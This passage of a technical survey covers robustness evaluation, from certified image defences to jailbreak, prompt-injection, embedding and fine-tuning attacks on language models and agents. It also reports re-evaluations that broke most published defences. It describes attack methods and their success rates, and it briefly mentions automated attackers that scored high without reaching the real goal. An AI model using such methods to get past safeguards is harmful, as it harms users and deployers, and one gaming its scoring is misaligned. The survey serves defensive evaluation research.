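| Training | Unaltered, budget 8 | PGD, budget 8 | Unaltered, budget 16 | PGD, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 85.2 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 |
| Single step, random start | 84.3 | 45.1 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Single step with GradAlign | 81.0 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
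| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2 | 48.4 | 68.7 | 9.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 33.2 |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets, but ten-step training was still better. Results for two-step training at a budget of 16 varied so much between runs that any single run could be far from the 9.9% average.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion used AutoAttack to check the GradAlign networks for masking. At a budget of 8, accuracy fell from 47.6% under PGD to 44.5% under AutoAttack, a typical drop. At 16 it fell from 28.9% to 20.6%, so a fairly thorough PGD attack had overstated these networks' robust accuracy by at least 8 points. They describe both drops as the same tendency, but the second is nearly three times as large. They give no AutoAttack figure for ten-step training at a budget of 16, so GradAlign may not be responsible for the larger drop.

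Qin and colleagues penalise the largest error of a straight-line prediction instead. Their local linearity measure is

γ = max over δ of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |,

where δ·∇ℓ(x) is the change in loss that the gradient predicts. In ordinary adversarial training, γ was around 10 with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 with four or more. Their training loss is

ℓ(x) + λγ + μ | δ*·∇ℓ(x) |,

where δ* is the change at which the prediction is worst, and λ and μ are weights. With two search steps and only the γ term, a network kept 44.5% accuracy under a strong attack. Ordinary adversarial training with two steps kept none.

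The next table gives accuracy in per cent for one network design on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. The stronger attack tries each wrong category in turn and succeeds if any of them works.

| Training | Unaltered | 20-step attack | Every category in turn | Drop between attacks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 8.0 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 51.6 | 49.5 | 2.2 |
| Local linearity | 86.8 | 54.2 | 51.1 | 3.1 |

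An evaluator who ran only the 20-step attack would rank adversarial training first, but it ranks last under the stronger attack. Qin and colleagues present the small drop for local linearity as a benefit of a smoother loss. TRADES had an even smaller drop here without their penalty, so the penalty isn't necessary for a small drop. However, TRADES can mask gradients at other settings.

On ImageNet with an attack budget of 4, training for local linearity kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for ordinary adversarial training. It also took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 chips. The 47.0% may be too high, because the researchers tested only 1,000 images and did not run the category-by-category attack, which they considered too slow. At a budget of 16, both methods kept about 6%, and training for local linearity lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 13 points.

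### Robust, or only easier to evaluate?

A model can have a smooth loss and still be fragile. Suppose two classifiers each have two categories and a margin that is linear in the image. Both give an image a margin of 2, but within the budget, an attacker can lower the first margin by 4, which causes an error, and the second by only 0.5. The gradient points the same way everywhere in both models, so the GradAlign penalty is zero for each. GradAlign helps the training attack find the right change, but the robustness has to come from training on the changed images.

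A penalty on γ discourages steep margins as well as jagged ones, because Qin and colleagues measure local linearity on the cross-entropy, which is curved even when the margin is linear. With two categories, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin. For the fragile model, the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13, but the gradient predicts a rise to only 0.60, so γ is about 1.52. For the other model, γ is about 0.015. Qin and colleagues derive an approximate bound that extends this result to many categories, but their ImageNet results still improved when they penalised the gradient term directly.

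For every allowed change, they also prove that

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + | δ·∇ℓ(x) | + γ.

Suppose the loss at the image is 0.2, the gradient term is at most 0.3 and γ is 0.1. Then the loss cannot exceed 0.6 anywhere within the budget. A cross-entropy below 0.69 means that the correct category has a probability above one half, so no adversarial example exists there. This would be a certificate if γ were exact, but training estimates γ with a gradient search. That search can miss the worst point, just as PGD can, so a proof needs a bound that does not depend on a search succeeding.

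### Bounding robustness from both sides

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly and for which there is also a proof that no allowed change alters the answer. It can only be too low, and accuracy after an attack can only be too high:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy after an attack.

Under the 0–1 loss, obscurity is the accuracy after the attack minus the true robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy is at least the verified accuracy, so obscurity is at most the accuracy after the attack minus the verified accuracy.

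Suppose an attack breaks 40 of 100 images and a verifier certifies 52, leaving 8 undecided. True robust accuracy is between 52% and 60%, and the obscurity to this attack is at most 8 points. If a stronger attack breaks 3 of the undecided images, the range narrows to between 52% and 57%, and the obscurity to the original attack is between 3 and 8 points. An image that the verifier certifies and an attack breaks would expose an error in one of the two programs.

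### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel with the range of values it may take and computes the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. The toy model from earlier has cat = 3x₁ + x₂ and dog = x₁ + 3x₂, and the image is (0.50, 0.40). With a budget of 0.02, the first pixel lies between 0.48 and 0.52 and the second between 0.38 and 0.42. The cat logit is then at least 1.82 and the dog logit at most 1.78, so the model outputs "cat" for every change within the budget and the image has a certificate.

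With a budget of 0.04, the method's bounds allow a cat logit as low as 1.74 and a dog logit as high as 1.86, so it can't certify the image. The model is still robust on this image. The two bounds can't be reached together, since the cat logit is lowest when the first pixel is dark and the dog logit is highest when that pixel is bright. A verifier that bounds the margin 2x₁ − 2x₂ directly finds a minimum of 0.04, which is above zero, and certifies the image.

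This slack grows with every layer, and for an ordinary deep network the final ranges are too wide to be useful. Stronger verifiers use tighter bounds and split the problem into cases, but the number of cases can grow exponentially.

Certified training attacks the difficulty from the other end, by teaching the network to keep its ranges narrow. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, start with an adversarially trained "teacher" and train a second network of the same design with the loss

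(1 − α) × KL(teacher's probabilities at x, student's probabilities at x′) + α × interval loss.

The first term trains the student to give the same answer on the attacked image x′ as the teacher gives on the original. The second is the cross-entropy at the worst logits that the intervals allow, and α is a small weight. If the interval loss has too little weight, the verifier cannot handle the resulting network, but too much weight lowers every kind of accuracy.

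The first term also gives the logits a finite target, whereas ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger margin. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the student's best margin between the two is log(80/10), or about 2.1.

Melis and colleagues then ran both AutoAttack and a verifier, α,β-CROWN. Accuracies below are percentages, and TinyImageNet is the 200-category image collection.

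| Images | Budget | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Certified | Most obscurity possible, in points | Teacher after AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 25.5 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 0.02 | 98.97 |
| Handwritten digits | 76.5 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 | 0.66 | 93.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 3.31 | 72.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 0.85 | 41.99 |
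| TinyImageNet | 1 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 2.95 | 33.16 |

For the CIFAR-10 student at a budget of 8, the vulnerable images that AutoAttack missed make up at most 0.85% of the whole test set. The network is therefore transparent in the sense of Uesato and colleagues, as shown by a proof rather than by the failure of a second attack. On the digits at the larger budget, the student's proven accuracy is higher than the teacher's accuracy after AutoAttack. This proves that the student is more robust than the teacher on those images, which attacks alone could not do.

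The teachers' certified accuracy was close to zero because the verifier proved nothing about the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. This result reflects the difficulty of the proof. The CIFAR-10 teacher's true robust accuracy at a budget of 8 could be anywhere from almost nothing to 41.99%. It is most likely near the top of that range, but the verifier did not prove this.

At that budget, the student's accuracy was almost 20 points lower on unaltered images and 5 points lower under AutoAttack. Whether the guarantee is worth this loss depends on how much it matters in the intended use.

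### Certified and attacked accuracy today

The figures in the next table all use CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8.

| Model | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, top of RobustBench by AutoAttack | 93.6% | 75.28% | – |
| Transformer by Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | – |
| Seven-layer teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Seven-layer student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
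| SortNet | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |

SortNet's certificates come from its design. It is a 1-Lipschitz network, meaning no logit can change by more than the most-changed pixel does. If the top logit leads the next by more than twice the per-pixel budget, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

Much of the gap between 75% and 40% probably comes from differences in network size and the amount of training data, rather than from requiring a proof. The seven-layer teacher, which was not trained to be certifiable, reached only 42% under AutoAttack.

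### Randomised smoothing

Interval methods need to see inside the network. Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, treats the network as a black box, which lets the method scale to ImageNet classifiers. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed that, for noise with standard deviation σ, the winning answer cannot change within a straight-line distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

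Here p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, p_B is the probability that it gets the second most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, and R is about 0.64.

The formula can be understood by picturing a flat border between two categories. If the border is 0.64 away from the input and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise pushes the input across the border 10% of the time. A curved border could produce the same 10%, but the input would still have to move at least 0.64 to change the smoothed answer, because a flat border is the worst case.

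This method is an exception to the advice to avoid randomness, because it is random but can still be verified. Noise obstructs gradient attacks on a smoothed classifier, but the guarantee doesn't rely on any attack. The formula holds for Gaussian noise, and some other random methods, such as randomly resizing images, give no such guarantee.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the evaluator estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance of error. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses between 1,000 and 100,000 samples. The number of samples limits how large R can be. For σ = 0.5 and a 0.1% chance of error, the largest R is about 1.23 with 1,000 samples and about 1.9 with 100,000, even if all the samples agree.

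*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. It also reports 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2 with a noise level of σ = 0.25. Under the standard formula with two competing categories, certifying that distance would require noise to change the model's answer less than once in 10¹⁵ samples, which no test could establish. The 8.52% figure must therefore come from a different guarantee or be a mistake.

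*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that the best certified results on ImageNet come from methods that include diffusion models, and that its own method is 9 to 12 times faster. So a diffusion model can be part of a defence with a guarantee even if it would be very hard to attack properly when used as a purifier.

### Limits of certificates

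Network size is the main obstacle to bound propagation, as the seven-layer networks and the 1,000-second failures suggest. Smoothing avoids that problem but requires extra computation for every answer.

A certificate also covers only one threat model. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an R of 0.64 guarantees safety against per-pixel changes of up to 0.64/√3,072, or about 2.9 on the 0–255 scale, well below the usual budget of 8. On a typical ImageNet input, the same R covers changes of less than half a brightness level. Neither guarantee covers a rotated image or a sticker placed on the object.

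Each proof applies to one image. For a new image whose correct label is unknown, the proof guarantees that small changes to the image will not alter the model's answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

A proof about exact numbers also does not automatically apply to a program that rounds them. Between 32 and 64, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.000004 apart, so a proven margin of 0.000001 between two logits of that size could vanish or change sign in the running program. The verifier can guard against this by bounding the total rounding error and requiring a margin larger than that bound.

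## Do these tests work for language models?

Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make a model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or other document, hoping someone else's AI agent will read and follow them. Several of the earlier diagnostics apply to both, but no standard attack on text is as dependable as PGD is on images. A failed automated attack is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

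### What changes when the input is text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient can show how to change those numbers, but an attacker who can only type has to choose among real tokens. Suppose each embedding were a single number, with the current token at 1.0 and its nearest neighbours at 0.2 and 3.0. The gradient might show that raising the number would help, and the best value might be 1.3, but the next token up is at 3.0, which may be worse than the starting point. In effect, every language model has a rounding step in front of it, even if nobody has added a defence.

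Exhaustive search is impossible too, because there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*). GCG, a widely used gradient attack, sends the target 512 queries at each of 500 steps to choose just 20 tokens, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

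*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) shows how much an attack's success depends on whether the input is text or an image. Two text attacks, each allowed to change 30 tokens, made the chatbot Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase at most 8% of the time. PGD on images succeeded every time against Mini GPT-4, which feeds pictures into an unmodified copy of Vicuna. Vicuna's resistance to the text attacks was therefore poor evidence of robustness, although an image may affect the model in ways that no text could.

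Language model researchers also have no agreed perturbation budget, meaning a limit on how much an attacker may change the input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that image researchers needed one because the correct label depends on the picture. A dangerous answer is dangerous whatever the prompt, so researchers almost always let a jailbreak attacker write anything. Under a literal reading of this rule, asking a model to repeat a harmful text would count as a successful attack.

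For agents, *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker's goal instead. An instruction in a document that the agent needs for its task counts as an attack only if it exceeds the authority of the document's owner. For example, exaggerating skills in a CV is not an attack, but including an instruction that tells a recruiting agent to hire the applicant is.

Researchers also have to judge whether an attack succeeded, and they usually use another language model to do this. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human labellers agreed with one such judge on only 1,437 (22%) of the 6,642 responses it had marked as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) Four other judges did only slightly better than a coin flip, on average, on the labelled responses. The sample leaves out obvious refusals, so judges would do better on a model's full output.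 Prompt injections are often easier to score, because software can check whether the agent tried to make a forbidden payment or send a forbidden email.

Finally, a commercial service may combine a model with input and output filters, and outsiders usually can't see what each part does. Rando and colleagues add that companies often update their systems without announcing it, so nobody can repeat earlier measurements.

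An automated attack can fail because of the model that writes it. Wang and colleagues used several language models to write prompt injections for the same agent. A GPT model's safety training made it refuse to write them, so its success rate was 29%, compared with at least 50% for three other models. An evaluator who used only the GPT model would have overstated the agent's robustness.

### Planted weaknesses in text

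The active test of Zimmermann and colleagues carries over well. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* applied the idea to GPT-2, a small early language model:

1. Take a fixed piece of text and put many different short token sequences in front of it.
2. Record which token the model produces next in each case, and pick one that appears about once in a million tries.
3. Ask the attack to find any sequence of the same length that produces this token.

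Brute force had already found a solution to each problem, yet ARCA, the stronger of the two text attacks, solved only 11.1% of them, and GBDA solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to change, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The same attacks' failures on Vicuna were therefore almost no evidence that it is robust.

These results concern attacks from 2021 and 2023 on an undefended model. None of the large re-evaluations of defences from 2025 and 2026 described below includes a planted weakness, so they lack this check on attacks that fail. A designer could plant one by training a model to give a harmless code word in response to certain prompts, then see whether the attack finds any of those prompts. The designer would need to set the difficulty carefully, because even an excellent attack would fail if only one secret phrase worked.

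### More attempts and more access

For text, the number of attempts can partly replace the perturbation budget. Attack success should never fall as attempts increase, provided the evaluator keeps every successful prompt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a few cases where an adaptive attack did worse than the fixed attack it started from, because it was required to produce something new and could not return the original text. Counting a case as broken if either attack succeeds removes the contradiction.

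Wang and colleagues plot only the best result so far, so their curve can never fall, as with the quantum classifier described earlier. Checking whether such a curve has levelled off is more useful. Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated search 800 queries and found that it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

A rising curve can also be misleading. Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a request, may use up to 10,000 samples. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, it will report a false success about 1% of the time with ten samples and almost always with 10,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request and multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged responses that are harmful.

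The rule that an attack with less access to the model should not beat one with more access is less useful for text. A black-box attack that beats PGD on an image model suggests masked gradients. But gradient attacks on text are unreliable even against ordinary models, and Nasr and colleagues generally recommend searching over wording instead. A win for the black-box attack is therefore normal and is little evidence about the defence. The comparison becomes useful again if the evaluator can change the model's embeddings or weights.

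### Attacks on embeddings

*Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) proposes changing the embeddings directly, without requiring them to match real tokens. This restores the continuous input that gradient attacks need. The attack does not limit the size of the change, so it can serve as the unlimited attack in the earlier list of warning signs.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) used it this way in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) had presented a training method that disrupts the internal activity leading to harmful answers, and reported low success rates for embedding attacks. Schwinn and Geisler found this suspicious because unlimited continuous attacks should normally succeed every time. The table gives success rates in per cent for two defended models.

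| Embedding attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Better optimisation | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| Better optimisation and 20 responses per request | 100 | 100 |

They checked 20 responses per model by hand and found only one false success, on a request for which other responses were genuinely harmful.

The same attack also succeeded every time on three other models, so it can expose a faulty evaluation but cannot rank defences. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that unrestricted embedding attacks essentially always succeed against every method. It lets the attacker control only some of the numbers in each embedding, such as 112 of 3,584. The evaluator can then plot attack success against the share the attacker controls, which works like a perturbation budget.

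This check is weaker than the one for images. A model cannot output a fact it never learned, however strong the attack, so a success rate below 100% is suspicious but not conclusive. A successful embedding attack also doesn't prove that a typed prompt could achieve the same result. Schwinn and Geisler consider the attacker unrealistically strong for a closed model, but not for one whose weights anyone can download.

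Embedding attacks are also fast. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, tested 33 open models with six text attacks, totalling 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. The text attacks took about 1,731 seconds per request on one graphics processor, compared with about five for an embedding attack and one for sending the request unaltered. Across model families, sending unaltered requests best predicted how the models ranked under the six attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement). A developer could use such a test to choose between versions of a model. It is a poor test for obscurity, because a model trained only to refuse plain requests would do better on it than under attack.

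### Attacks on the weights

Che and colleagues let the attacker change the model itself. They studied unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge, in this case about potentially dangerous biology. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that some of their models answered correctly. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best attack on the model's internals |
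|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

After representation rerouting, the model appeared to have lost the knowledge, and text attacks recovered almost none of it. A little further training (fine-tuning) brought most of it back. The fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates, so it more likely restored old knowledge than taught the model new biology. TAR was more resistant, but the model often struggled to write fluently, so this resistance has little practical value.

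On 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five text attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied another text attack, whose details most of the team did not know, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Attacks with stronger access should do at least as well, and they usually did. On the other five models, an evaluator would know from the text attack's better result that fine-tuning had missed something.

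The 38-point gap for representation rerouting is a good reason to keep looking for prompts that recover the knowledge. But perhaps no prompt would, so the gap doesn't measure obscurity if attackers can only type prompts. All the models came from Llama 3 8B, so the relationship may differ for other models.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues gave the largest demonstration that language-model defences can hide their weaknesses. They chose 12 defences of four kinds: special prompts, training on known attacks, filters that look for malicious text, and tests that rely on information the attacker supposedly lacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing the defence with a fixed list of attacks or a general-purpose algorithm.

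The researchers attacked each defence with the methods they thought most likely to work, choosing from gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. All four methods generate an attack, score the result and use it to improve the next attempt. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and the rate against Circuit Breakers reached 100%. The researchers checked the successes by hand because their automated attackers sometimes learned to get a high score without achieving the real goal.

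The next table compares a fixed attack with the automated search on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
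| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a designer who tested only with that attack could have reported a perfect score for a defence that did nothing. The undefended agent's obscurity to the fixed attack was at least 75 points.

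Nasr and colleagues write that the two prompting defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. This may be real protection or a failure of the search, which ran only once per case and whose results varied a lot between runs. The researchers believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

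More than 500 people also took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the contestants and the search attacked, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans because many people tried each combination. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

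Most human attempts failed. With MELON in place, fewer than 3% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models, so a few testers could easily have found nothing. The contest took place in 2025, and the search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

### Defences that limit what an agent can do

The 12 defences leave out an important class, system-level defences, which restrict the actions an agent may take instead of trying to recognise malicious text. For example, a defence may fix the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside documents. Nasr and colleagues skipped defences of this kind because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen tasks, and noted that such defences suit only a limited range of work.

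AutoDojo covers ten defences, four of them system-level. Its attacker sees only whether an attack succeeded and has six rounds to improve it. On GPT-4o-mini, it raised the attack success rate against PIGuard, a filter, from 0% to 28.0%, and against DataFilter from 12.6% to 33.4%. The system-level defences held up much better. The rate against DRIFT, which uses a language model to judge some instructions, rose only from 2.6% to 6.4%.

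The difference was largest when users left the choice of action to outside content, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The attack succeeded against PIGuard 54.2% of the time in these cases, compared with 17.3% when the user specified everything. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, it succeeded at most 11% of the time for every type of task.

Two of the defences, CaMeL and ROPE, track where information comes from. If someone writes the right rules for them, rewording an attack cannot get around them. This is the closest counterpart here to a certificate, but it covers only the actions that the rules control. Ma and three co-authors on *AutoDojo* also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

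These defenses often made the agents less useful. On Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.2% to 45.6%, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7 points.

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues tested eight defences in more realistic environments, with 12 rounds of adaptation. The table shows percentages for AppWorld, which simulates a personal assistant using everyday apps. Meta-SecAlign ran on a different model from the other defences.

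| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 82.5 |
| Spotlighting | 25.0 | 80.4 |
| MELON | 35.4 | 65.1 |
| DRIFT | 22.9 | 70.5 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.1 | 22.9 |

DRIFT did much worse here than in *AutoDojo*. Meta-SecAlign appears to do far better here than in tests by Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks on it succeeded 96% of the time, but an agent that completes few of its user's tasks may also fail at the attacker's. CaMeL completed no ordinary tasks on a benchmark of command-line work, so failed attacks there are not evidence of security. Wang and colleagues add that problems delivering the attack text affected the CaMeL results.

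An evaluator should therefore check that the agent works and that it has read the planted text before crediting the defence for a failed attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that no defence they tested was both highly secure and highly useful. They did not test Progent or ROPE.

### Which attacker should set the standard?

Nasr and colleagues argue for testing defences against an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power. They want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break, and they don't consider a system secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day.

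Ma and colleagues consider such attacks a valuable stress test but object that human involvement makes them hard to repeat or run at scale. They prefer an attacker who resembles an ordinary outsider. They also describe the attacker in the earlier study as having access to the model's weights. This overstates the difference, because Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one of the 12 defences, and their search worked without gradients.

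The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues help to explain the disagreement. They give several reasons to evaluate a defence, including protecting a system from people who will attack it and learning its worst-case behaviour. A company estimating next month's fraud losses can reasonably model the attackers it expects, but a designer who claims that a defence is robust needs to test it against the strongest attacker available.

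Results for a limited attacker also become outdated quickly. With the same number of trials on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, *AutoDojo* succeeded 52.4% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the best of four earlier methods. Anyone can rent the kind of model that wrote *AutoDojo*'s attacks. Even if each attempt rarely works, the chance of at least one success grows when an attacker can keep trying, as with the random image defences described earlier.

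Rando and colleagues agree that layers of safeguards and some secrecy have protected users, and they consider the view that these may be enough to make failures rare. But they warn that the same measures prevent the adaptive tests that would reveal the remaining weaknesses. They say newer models may well be harder to attack on average, with little improvement in the worst case.

They also discuss the opposite complaint, that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones and should expect slower progress. They recommend keeping both kinds of work but labeling them clearly. Demonstrating harm in a real product is worthwhile even if nobody can measure it precisely. For scientific progress, they recommend narrow problems that can be formally defined, such as jailbreaks with a fixed-length prefix. An evaluator could then plot success against the number of tokens the attacker controls,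 much as image researchers plot accuracy against ε.
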